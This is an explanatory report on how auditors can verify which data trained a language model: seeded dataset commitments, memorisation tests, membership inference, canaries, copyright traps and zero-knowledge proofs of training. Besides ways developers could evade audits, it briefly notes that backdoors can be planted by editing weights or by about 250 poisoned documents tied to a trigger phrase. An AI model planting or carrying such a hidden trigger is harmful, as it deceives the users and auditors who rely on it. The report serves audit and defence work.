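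A continuous record of the training run would help tie the data to the model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs on the developer's computers and takes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. The program confirms that each step starts where the previous one ended, and replays some steps at random. This makes it much harder to insert undeclared steps between two checkpoints. For a model with about 2 billion weights, the program increased training time by at most 19 percent. However, the practical version depends on the developer being unable to tamper with a program running on its own machines.

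Without such a record, an auditor who has replayed 25 intervals has no direct evidence about the other 475. Proof-of-Training-Data describes a check that takes less compute than replaying and that an auditor can apply to every checkpoint. The auditor looks for traces of the declared data in the weights.

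## What can the weights reveal about the data they were trained on?

A language model predicts text it was recently trained on slightly better than other, similar text. An auditor who has the checkpoints can measure this difference to test a developer's account of which documents the model was trained on and when. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) built a protocol on this effect in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They also introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for the general problem of convincing an auditor which data produced a given set of weights.

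Shavit had already encountered this problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs. Under this plan, the auditor obtains snapshots of some of the weights during training and later asks for a training transcript that leads to each snapshot. This forces the developer to reveal its real data only if the auditor can recognise a false transcript.

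### Uniqueness and faithfulness

A valid protocol has to accept an honest developer with high probability. It also has to reject, with high probability, any false transcript that someone could feasibly compute, including the expensive forgeries that proof of learning ignores. Choi and colleagues break the requirement down into two conditions:

- **Uniqueness:** the developer can't find a second dataset that would genuinely lead to the same final weights, even if it has a lot of time to search.
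- **Faithfulness:** the auditor can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced.

Without uniqueness, a developer could claim that training started from the finished weights, leaving the auditor nothing to replay. Without faithfulness, the developer could make up most of the checkpoints and hope the auditor replays only genuine ones.

### A seed computed from the dataset

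Known attacks on proof of learning exploit the developer's freedom to choose. A forger can pick starting weights close to the ones it wants to end with. It can also design or rearrange the training examples so that each step pushes the weights in a convenient direction. Choi and colleagues take these choices away. Before training, the developer has to:

1. hash every document;
2. join the hashes, add a 32-bit random number r and hash the result to get a seed;
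3. feed the seed into a public random-number generator to get the starting weights;
4. feed the seed into another public generator to get the order of the documents, and set aside the last ones as held-out documents that it will not train on.

```
seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), ..., H(dn), r)
```

Suppose a developer trains on the example corpus in this way and later deletes one novel from its records. Removing the novel's hash from the formula changes the seed, which in turn changes the starting weights and the position of nearly every other document in the training order. The real checkpoints still match the old order, so the auditor will notice that they don't match the new one. The developer could train again on the shortened corpus, but the final weights would be different.

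Specially designed documents fail for a similar reason. To work out which text would push the weights in a certain direction, a forger has to know the weights when training reaches it. But any edit to the text changes the seed, which moves it to a different place in the training order. Nobody has yet found a way to write texts that have the desired effect wherever they appear in that order.

The argument about starting weights is less rigorous. Two units in the same layer of a neural network can swap places without changing what the network computes. A layer with 100 units therefore has 100!, or about 10^158, equivalent arrangements. Rearranging the starting weights in one of these ways rearranges the final weights in the same way. Choi and colleagues argue that if these versions of the final weights are far apart, a random start has almost no chance of leading to one particular version.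 They acknowledge that the argument fails for very simple models, some of which reach the same weights from any start, and they leave the exact conditions open.

An auditor needs only the documents' hashes to recompute the seed. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree so that the developer can reveal only the documents the auditor asks about. If training has several stages, the developer computes a new seed for each stage's dataset.

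The seed alone doesn't prove that the developer used the dataset. Birch could compute a seed from the example corpus, start from the correct weights and then train on pirated books. To catch this, the auditor has to examine the later checkpoints.

### Does a checkpoint fit its declared data?

The memorisation test uses the model's loss on a text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text's tokens. Lower is better. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define:

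```
M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d
```

M shows how much better the model predicts d than it predicts held-out text. Some documents are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them, such as standard legal notices, so the auditor also calculates how much M changed over an interval:

```
jump(d, i) = M(d, checkpoint i) − M(d, checkpoint i − 1)
```

For example, suppose that before an interval the average loss on held-out documents is 3.12 and the loss on d is 3.11, so M is 0.01. After the interval, the losses are 3.10 and 3.02, so M is 0.08. The increase of 0.07 suggests that the developer trained on d during the interval.

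A single jump is weak evidence, but the auditor can combine many. To check the declared order, the auditor estimates the median jump for documents from the whole dataset, then samples documents the developer says it used in the interval and counts how many have a jump above the median. If the developer had not used these documents in the interval, each would have about a 50 percent chance of exceeding the median, and the chance of at least 600 out of 1,000 doing so would be less than one in a billion.

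The auditor can also estimate how many documents the developer skipped. It first finds a threshold that the jumps of 10 percent of held-out documents fall below. Documents the developer trained on rarely have jumps this small, but about 10 percent of skipped documents do, because they behave like held-out ones. If 2 percent of the sampled documents fall below the threshold, the developer can have skipped at most about 20 percent of the interval, since skipping more would have put more of the sample below the threshold.

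### The experiments

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one epoch. The run took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. They also analysed public checkpoints from three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's makers released the exact order of the training data.

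In the GPT-2 run, memorisation of each interval's documents on average peaked at the checkpoint right after that interval, then gradually declined. The pattern also appeared in a run with two epochs. It disappeared when the documents were assigned to intervals in random order instead of their true order. A sample of 1 percent of the documents was usually enough to show the pattern.

The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, small samples often failed to show the effect, but it was still clear in the largest model. This is encouraging for audits of commercial models, though these are far larger than any model tested.

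The team then simulated several kinds of false transcript:

- **Joining two runs.** After the ninth checkpoint, the transcript switched to checkpoints from a different run. The weights moved unusually far at the join, and traces of the earlier intervals' documents suddenly vanished.
- **Invented checkpoints.** The forger calculated weighted averages of two real checkpoints to fill the gap between them. It could choose these so that the loss on held-out documents looked normal, but the invented checkpoints failed the memorisation test with a sample of only 1 percent.
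- **Skipped documents.** The developer left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of an interval's documents. The test consistently distinguished these cases from honest training on GPT-2. It did not work well on the smallest Pythia model.
- **Added documents.** The developer secretly added 50 percent more web text to one interval, or 5 percent more text in the form of computer code. The memorisation test noticed nothing, because it examines only declared documents. The weights did move suspiciously far in the affected intervals, and replay confirmed the deception.

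In another test on the smallest Pythia model, the developer added only about 3 percent more text to one interval. Replay still revealed the addition, and when the interval was in the middle of training, the unusual movement of the weights was visible too.

A developer might try to hide added documents by skipping an equal number of declared ones, so that the weights move a normal distance. The test for skipped documents can help detect this swap.

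### What the check costs

In the full protocol, the auditor checks the seed, the starting weights and the final weights, then applies the inexpensive tests to every interval. Any suspicious intervals go on a list for replay, along with some that the auditor picks at random. If the auditor uses a 1 percent sample, the memorisation tests for each interval require loss calculations for:

- the interval's sampled documents at the checkpoint before the interval and again at the checkpoint after it, or 2 percent in total;
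- a sample of the same size from the whole dataset, or 1 percent;
- a held-out sample of the same size, or 1 percent.

This is equivalent to calculating the loss once on 4 percent of the training data. Calculating the loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text, because training also has to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore:

```
4 × 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.0133, or about 1.3 percent of the training run
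```

This leaves out the compute needed for hashing and replay. In the example run of 500 intervals, replaying 25 would add another 5 percent.

### What the tests would miss

When Birch packed Books3 into two of the 500 intervals, replaying 25 random intervals had about a 10 percent chance of exposing it. The low-compute tests make this plan much riskier for Birch because they cover every interval. If the books replaced corpus documents, Birch would have skipped about 60 percent of the declared text in each of the two intervals. If Birch added the books to the declared text, the weights would probably move conspicuously far. If Birch spread the books evenly across all the intervals, these tests would probably miss them, but an exact replay of any interval would expose them.

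A smaller secret dataset is harder to find. A gigabyte of dangerous biology papers, or about 250,000 documents, would make up only 0.6 percent of two intervals. The tests that need little compute would probably miss it, and the auditor would again have only about a 10 percent chance of replaying the right interval. Choi and colleagues admit that their protocol misses modest additions to a few intervals, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to certain inputs. An attacker could also insert a backdoor by slightly editing the weights. A developer might conceal a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

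The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Those attempts make up much of the training data, so there is no complete dataset to hash before training starts.

Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor may see the training data, weights and code and will keep them secret. The 1 percent sample shows the auditor as many documents as replaying 1 percent of the run would, and any replay shows more. The developer could instead hand over only hashes and supply the data itself on an offline computer cluster that both sides trust. The auditor would still need hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. If the auditor can't get it, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a chosen interval and save checkpoints more often, so the auditor has to replay only a short stretch.

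They describe their tests as an opening proposal without a proof of security. Liu and Sharma reject memorisation tests as the basis for their own system because finding the correct traces of all the declared data doesn't rule out additional data. Their program instead multiplies the weights by fixed random vectors at every step and records a hash of the result. Changing only a few weights almost certainly alters the hash, so a cheat who wants to keep the hash the same has to change many weights at once, which a replay is more likely to reveal. The program also records hashes of the text in a way that lets an auditor later search the training data for a passage.

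### Traces in the finished model

All the tests so far need intermediate checkpoints, but the final weights still contain some information about the order of training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a palimpsest, a parchment reused after its earlier writing was scraped off, because later training weakens the traces of earlier documents without completely removing them. As a result, the finished model tends to predict documents from later in the run slightly better than earlier ones.

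They use this to show that one model derives from another. They tested more than 40 modified versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of matching the training order as well as the modified version did. They also compared two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights that had trained on much the same text in different orders. One model's predictions clearly reflected its own training order, while the other's showed almost no connection to that order.

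An auditor who has only the finished model could use the same method to check a declared training order. With this check alone, the developer could easily cheat by sorting the documents by how well the model predicts them and declaring that to be the order. The seed computed from the dataset prevents this because it fixes the order. The developer could still try all 4.3 billion values of the 32-bit random number and pick the one that fits best, so the auditor should require a match that is much less likely than one in 4.3 billion to occur by chance.

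### Membership inference

The illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on a drawing has neither checkpoints nor a list of the training data, but can try membership inference, which uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that this could work on models trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their test datasets contained hospital discharge records, where merely being included can be sensitive.

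Membership inference works much less well on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested one of the strongest known methods. This method trains many extra models, some with a given document and some without, and determines which group the suspect model resembles more. They trained over 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and generally used 128 for each test.

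They measured success with a score called AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When the models trained for one epoch on a typical amount of data, the score stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. Training a mid-sized model for ten epochs raised its score to 0.797, but developers of large models often use most of their data only once.

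Of the 1,000 documents that the method most confidently assigned to one model's training data, 287 weren't in it. Many individual verdicts could also change if the model had trained on the same documents in a different order. An outsider using this method on a commercial model would have to know how the developer trained it and pay for many similar training runs.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a much better method would not produce convincing evidence. A judge needs to know the false-positive rate, which is how often the method would indicate that a developer had used the document when it hadn't. Measuring this rate would require training the same model many times without the document. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data, and even a single run would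 be too expensive.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each:

- A newspaper could test the method on articles it published after the developer collected its data. But these articles cover newer events, so the model may predict older articles better even if it trained on none of them.
- It could use only articles from just before and just after the cutoff date. These are more alike, but the developer may have copied the newspaper's website long before that date, and then none of the articles would be in the training data.
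- An author could compare a published book with unpublished drafts. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still predict the published version better, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these attacks often wrongly flag items as training data when they only closely resemble it. A developer could demonstrate such errors in court to discredit the auditor.

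The memorisation test in Proof-of-Training-Data largely avoids this objection. The seed determines the random order of the documents and which ones are held out, so the two groups differ only by chance. The auditor can therefore calculate how likely a result would be if the developer had not followed the declared order. But the test works only if the developer prepares for it before training and opens its records afterwards.

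### Canaries

An outsider can create a similar random comparison by adding a canary to a document before publishing it. A canary is a random string that someone adds to data so they can look for traces of it in a model later. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher later measures how well a suspect model predicts the real number compared with all the other numbers the publisher could have picked.

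If the model never trained on the number, the publisher's choice could not have influenced it. The real number is then equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so for N possible numbers:

```
chance that the real number is among the top k ≤ k / N
```

With a billion possible numbers, the real one has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking among the top 1,000 by luck. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

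The number also has to be meaningless, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere. A publisher can hide it in a web page's code, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. If another website copies the article along with its hidden number, the result shows only that the developer used some copy.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, developed this into a method for whole collections of documents. The owner either adds the same random string to many documents or replaces letters with characters that look identical but have different computer codes. Letter replacements by several owners weaken one another as marks, but random strings hardly interfere with each other.

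To test whether random strings in training data leave detectable traces in a large model, researchers used hashes that already appeared in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Hashes look like random strings, and programmers often paste them into online discussions. Detection was reliable for hashes that appeared at least about 90 times among the 341 billion tokens, and some of the longest hashes left a very strong trace after only 12 appearances. "Reliable" here allowed a false-positive rate of up to 5 percent, which would be too high for a serious accusation without further evidence.

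The trace gets weaker as the dataset grows and stronger as the model grows. A string that appeared 90 times in BLOOM's data would have to appear about 2,600 times in the example corpus of 10 trillion tokens to be equally frequent, though fewer appearances might be enough with a larger model. A newspaper could publish a string that many times, but a novelist with three books would struggle to.

### Copyright traps

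Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to catch people who copy their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same with books. They inserted invented passages into thousands of public-domain books, which then became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights that trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table shows the AUC of their best method for telling these passages from similar ones outside the training data:

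| Length of the passage | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even 100 repetitions of a 50-token passage were practically undetectable. The best result required 1,000 repetitions of a 100-token passage. That adds 100,000 tokens of traps to a single book, and the average book in the collection had about 98,000 tokens. Unusual wording raised the score from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the least predictable. An author can't fill half a book with strange passages, but an online publisher could hide them across many web pages.

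Ordinary data cleaning may remove the traps by accident. Many developers delete duplicate documents, which leaves traps in otherwise different documents untouched, but some also delete repeated passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes "fuzzy" traps, which are meant to survive the deletion of repeated passages. According to the paper, a developer who knows about the traps could still remove them deliberately.

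Newer designs make traps look more like ordinary text. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes planting invented facts. The owner can later ask the finished chatbot about them, without access to the probabilities behind its answers. These facts survived data filtering better than earlier marks. Another method subtly steers a document's topic. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that this method achieved an AUC above 0.86 even after complete paraphrasing.

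A developer can also weaken the traces without looking for canaries. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted texts between zero and 256 times. A text left weaker traces in models trained on the larger dataset, and those traces could vanish if the text appeared only early in training. *Hubble* recommends using more data and placing sensitive text early in the run to protect private information. A developer that follows this advice to protect privacy also makes canaries harder to detect.

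Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a response to a trigger phrase, which suggests a stronger marker. An owner could choose a trigger at random and later test whether a model responds to it more than to other phrases. But this would be sabotage unless the response was harmless, and nobody has shown that a harmless response would be as durable.

### Getting the text itself back

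A model may also reproduce a passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence that the model was trained on the passage if the prompt is short and the passage is long and hard to guess. The prompt then has so many plausible continuations that an exact match is very unlikely to be chance. The New York Times used this kind of evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

Few documents leave traces this strong. Hayes and colleagues examined the 713 training documents that their method had correctly identified with the most confidence. Even the easiest of these to extract would take about 230,000 queries to the model for a 90 percent chance of getting the passage back.

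### Can a canary do the work of a sentinel?

Canaries resemble the sentinels in a POR, but a missing canary proves less than a missing sentinel. A server that has kept the file can return every sentinel exactly, so a missing or incorrect one proves damage. A model trained on a canary, however, may show no trace of it. Detecting a canary is strong evidence that the developer used the document, but failing to detect one doesn't show whether the developer used it. The developer may have left out the document, filtered out the canary, or trained on both too early in the run for the canary to remain detectable.

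Canaries are also harder to hide than sentinels. Encryption disguises sentinels, but a developer has to be able to read its training text, so a random string stands out in a news article. The developer can delete every suspicious string and lose almost nothing.

An auditor might plant several canaries in the developer's dataset, so that finding none in the model would be some evidence that it wasn't trained on that dataset. Suppose earlier honest runs had shown that 60 percent of such canaries remain detectable. If the auditor planted 20 and found none, the chance of this in an honest run would be 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million. But this assumes that the canaries are detectable independently of one another, and one cleaning step could remove all of them. The auditor would also need the detection rate for a model and dataset of similar size, because the rate varies so much between training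 runs.

A cooperative developer could help to measure that rate. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model write unique canaries that resemble the real data. The paper tests this by fine-tuning a model with 12 billion weights on emails from the energy company Enron. It recommends adding canaries to the training run that produces the final model, so that the results apply to the model people will use. The method is meant to measure how much private data a model might leak, so an honest developer has good reason to leave the canaries in, but a developer that wants to deceive an auditor does not.

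Proof-of-Training-Data comes closer to a sentinel test because it uses the dataset's own documents, which the developer can't remove as suspicious. If the auditor keeps the sample secret until the developer has committed to its checkpoints, the developer can't give the sampled documents special treatment either. The auditor looks for traces of these documents right after the interval in which the developer says it used them, before later training has weakened the traces. If too many are missing, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the developer skipped documents, and can replay the interval to find out.

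## Can cryptographic proofs or trusted hardware replace the re-run?

An auditor needs the documents, the checkpoints and suitable hardware to replay training. A developer that treats its data as a trade secret may refuse to hand any of it over. Two other approaches leave the data with the developer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves mathematically that it computed the weights from the committed data. With hardware attestation, a chip designed to resist tampering by the developer signs a record of what it ran.

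### What a proof of training states

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For training, the statement is roughly:

```
I know a dataset with Merkle root R and starting weights with hash h0.
Running training procedure P on them gives weights with hash hT.
```

The auditor sees R, h0, hT and usually P, but no documents and no weights.

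Suppose Birch, which trained on pirated books, tries to prove this statement with the root of the example corpus and the hash of its own weights. The statement is false because training on the corpus would not have produced those weights, and a sound proof system makes it infeasible to construct a valid proof of a false statement. Alder's statement is true, so Alder can prove it. A storage audit can't distinguish the two companies because its answers don't depend on the weights, but this proof can because the weights are part of the statement.

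A proof that covers every training step leaves no unchecked intervals in which a developer could secretly train on Books3. If the starting weights were also freshly generated random numbers, the final weights can't depend on anything outside the committed dataset, which would establish exclusivity for this one set of weights. The proof would not show whether the committed dataset contains pirated books rewritten by another model, or whether its licence labels are true.

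Unlike proof of learning, such a proof also stops a developer that is willing to pay for a second training run.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, an auditor could repeat the multiplication, but Freivalds' algorithm needs much less work. The auditor picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For example:

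```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |    r = | 1 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |        | 2 |

B × r       = (17, 23)
A × (B × r) = (63, 143)
C × r       = (63, 143)
```

If the developer had changed the 22 in C to 23, the last line would be (65, 143) and the check would fail. For matrices with n rows and columns, the check takes about n² multiplications instead of n³. Proof systems for neural networks often use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which tests a long sum at random points. These systems combine it with commitments so that the auditor never sees the matrices.

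Some parts of a neural network aren't multiplications or additions. ReLU, a common operation, replaces every negative number with zero, and a proof built from multiplication and addition can't directly ask whether a number is negative. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the developer split each number into bits, including a sign bit s that is 1 for negative numbers. The proof then checks three equations:

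- b × (b − 1) = 0 for every bit b, so each bit is 0 or 1;
- the bits, weighted by their place values, add up to the original number;
- the output equals (1 − s) × the number.

For an input of −5, the sign bit s is 1 and the output is 0, while for an input of 5, s is 0 and the output is 5. The proof uses the same sign bit for backpropagation, the part of a training step that calculates how to adjust the weights.

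These checks need exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, so A × (B × r) and C × r would usually differ slightly even if C were correct. Existing proof systems therefore convert the model's numbers into integers. *zkDL* multiplies each number by 65,536 and stores it as a 32-bit integer. The proof then covers a training run in integer arithmetic, so it can't verify the exact weights of a model already trained in bfloat16, the usual format.

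### How large a model can a developer prove?

Sun and colleagues tested their system on a simple image classifier with about 10 million weights. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, with 64 images per batch, proving a training step took 0.84 seconds, but only if the developer proved at least 16 steps together. Proving steps one at a time took 6.2 seconds each, and a version that also handled each layer separately took 49 seconds per step. To combine steps, the developer has to keep the weights from all of them until the proof is finished.

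For groups of 16 steps, checking took almost as long as proving, whereas most proof systems make checking far faster. With groups of 1,024 steps, checking time fell to 0.19 seconds per step. Both sides have to agree on the network's structure and the training settings in advance, so the system hides the data and weights but not the model's design.

Later systems include Kaizen, which also proves the training of deep networks, and VeriLoRA (2026), which proves fine-tuning steps on a language model with 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step on an A100. Their June 2026 comparison of proof systems lists none that handles a larger model, either for training or for running a finished one.

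VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning done with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. This involves far less computation than training all 13 billion weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA might train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even so, proving 500,000 fine-tuning steps one after another on one GPU would take about four years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving the training of a leading model with existing methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of the training.

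### ZKPROV

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, avoid this cost by not proving the training steps. Their example is a hospital that wants a medical chatbot to rely only on approved patient data. The system works as follows:

1. The hospital builds a hash tree over its dataset. It signs a short description containing the tree's root, the dataset's topics and an identifier, and gives everything to the developer.
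2. The developer fine-tunes a model on the dataset and subtracts the old weights from the new ones.
3. It commits to the signed description and to these differences. From the random numbers used in the commitments, it derives a list of multipliers. It multiplies each difference by its multiplier and adds up the results to get one "binding value" per layer.
4. When a user asks a question, the developer sends the answer with a zero-knowledge proof.

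The proof shows that the hospital signed the description, that the developer calculated the multipliers and binding values correctly, that the differences equal the new weights minus the old ones, and that a hash links the description to this question and answer.

None of this involves training. Suppose a layer has only two weights and the multipliers are 3 and 1. Alder fine-tuned on the hospital's data, which changed the weights by 1 and −2. Birch has the same signed dataset but fine-tuned on something else, which changed them by 4 and 0. Their binding values are:

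```
Alder:  1 × 3 + (−2) × 1 = 1
Birch:  4 × 3 +   0  × 1 = 12
```

Both values are correct, so both companies can produce a valid proof. Birch doesn't have to forge a signature or break a commitment.

Namazi and colleagues' security theorem doesn't support their claim that their proofs make it statistically implausible for a model to have reached its weights without training on the hospital's data. The theorem defines a successful forgery as one that uses a description the hospital never signed. Birch's description carries a genuine signature, so its false claim falls outside this definition. The proofs also don't cover the calculation that turns the question into the answer, so they don't show that the committed weights produced the answer.

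The binding shows that the developer has a genuine signed description and has tied it to one set of weights and one conversation. This could help a hospital that later obtains other evidence of cheating. The binding is much closer to a signed provenance record than to a proof of training, although it keeps the weights and the description private.

It is also fast for the same reason. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 800 medical question-and-answer examples. On a MacBook Air, creating a proof for 32 layers took about 1.5 seconds and checking it took about 1.1 seconds.

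### Licences and quotas

A proof of the training steps can also check the labels on the documents used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) describes such a system for LoRA fine-tuning. Each leaf of the developer's Merkle tree combines a training example with its source, licence and a hash of the software that cleaned it. Before training, the developer also publishes the hash of a policy that lists acceptable licences, approved cleaning software and limits on each category of data.

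For every training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed tree, that its labels satisfied the policy and that the update to the weights was correct. Each proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step, so omitting or inserting a step breaks the chain of hashes. The developer then combines the proofs into one.

The system enforces quotas by counting. If the policy allows at most 5,000 medical examples per epoch, each medical example in a batch adds one to a hidden counter, and the developer proves that the total is no higher than 5,000. The auditor doesn't learn which examples the developer used. For composition claims, this is more precise than a random sample because it counts every example instead of estimating a share from some of them. The proof still depends on the labels, so Books3 would pass if it were falsely labelled as MIT-licensed.

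The developer can either draw its batches from a public seed, so that the auditor can recompute the selection, or keep the selection secret and prove only that every example was in the tree. Akgül and colleagues suggest alternating between the two.

The paper reports that proving a step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for texts of 2,048 tokens, and that checking the final proof, which was 4 to 6 megabytes, took less than 0.2 seconds. These figures are hard to use because the description of the experimental setup doesn't give the base model's name or size, and it describes the proof software only as a "modern SNARK/STARK stack", which covers two large families of proof systems. Without the model's size, readers can't tell whether 16.8 seconds is an improvement on VeriLoRA's 250 seconds.

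The system also replaces some operations with approximations and accepts results within a set tolerance. As in replay, a looser tolerance makes cheating easier. The chain of proofs begins with a public base model, so it doesn't cover the data used to train that model.

### A proposal for the largest runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to apply zero-knowledge proofs to the initial training of the largest models. They keep the developer's GPUs and their usual number formats, and have the developer prove only small, randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Nobody has built the complete system. It would work as follows:

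1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that fixes the dataset's Merkle root, the root of the starting weights and a private description of a training step. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed its description. This ties the description to a real calculation.
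3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six arrays of intermediate results in every layer, at every step. The developer publishes these roots in a chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before.
4. Network taps, devices that the auditor installs on the cables between servers, hash the traffic.
5. After the last step, the auditor signs the end of the chain to freeze the record and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer has to prove.
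6. The developer re-runs the chosen steps on its own GPUs. It proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed documents and weights, and that they match the published roots and the recorded traffic.

Under the proposal, the developer still does the re-run, but in private, and the auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

The taps provide the only evidence that the developer doesn't produce itself. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of roots for a training run that never happened. They also let the auditor count the exchanges between servers, which reveals undeclared steps. But the basic design assumes that nobody has compromised the taps and that the developer isn't colluding with whoever controls them. The taps also record nothing about training on other computers.

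### Why 4,605 numbers?

Freivalds' algorithm doesn't work with a GPU's rounded results, so the proof has to recalculate individual numbers the way the GPU did, including the rounding. The software expresses each multiplication and addition as about 90 constraints, which are equations that a valid proof must satisfy. Checking every number in one large matrix multiplication would take about 50 trillion constraints.

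The developer therefore proves 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each result it has to check. This is about ten times the 460 blocks in the PDP example. If at least 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, the formula for spot checks puts the chance of missing all of them at:

```
0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20
```

Checking each number takes far more work in attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, and the proposal uses only 500 numbers there.

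With this sampling, a proof of one complete training step for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, would need about 26 trillion constraints. The estimated costs of different proofs, at $2 per GPU-hour, are:

| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forwards or backwards | 11 minutes | $360 |
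| One complete step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mix of 10,610 proofs for a run of 100,000 steps. Only ten of these proofs would cover a complete step. The full set would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

### Which steps does the audit miss?

The chance of 10^−20 applies to the numbers within a result that the auditor checks. The chance that the auditor never picks a dishonest step is much higher. If a developer had falsified 1 percent of its steps, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen steps would miss all the false ones about 4 times in 100,000.

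In the example run of 500,000 steps, Books3 would fill about 1,230 steps if Birch packed it as tightly as possible. Checking 1,000 random steps would catch Birch about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for replaying 25 intervals. If Birch trained on 20,000 dangerous documents in a single step, the same check would have a 0.2 percent chance of including that step. The proposal states this limitation and describes its guarantee as suitable for detecting larger-scale cheating.

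A thousand complete proofs would also cost $14 million, or 14 percent of the budget. The developer could save money by proving only part of each chosen step, but the audit might then miss a fault in another layer.

Storage is another difficulty, because the developer has to be able to reproduce any step the auditor chooses. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy at every step of the example run would require 405 petabytes. The cost estimate assumes that the developer keeps only the last 100 copies, or 81 terabytes. This works if the auditor issues challenges during training, before the developer deletes the copies needed to answer them. Otherwise, the developer has to replay training from older checkpoints. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, reaching 1,000 randomly chosen steps would mean repeating more than half of the run.

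### Claims about data content

The developer can also register claims before training starts, and every later proof must be consistent with them. To enforce a limit on total computation, each proof adds the computation used in the current step to a running total and checks that the total is still below the limit. The same method works for tokens, so it could enforce a cap on training tokens if two governments agreed on one.

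The developer might claim that a public classifier would flag less than 3 percent of its documents as harmful. To check this, the auditor picks documents at random from the committed dataset, and the developer runs the classifier on them inside the zero-knowledge proof, revealing only how many it flagged. The margin of error and the effect of the classifier's mistakes are the same as in an ordinary spot check, but the auditor no longer has to see the sampled documents. The proposal does not separately estimate how much computation it takes to run a classifier inside a proof.

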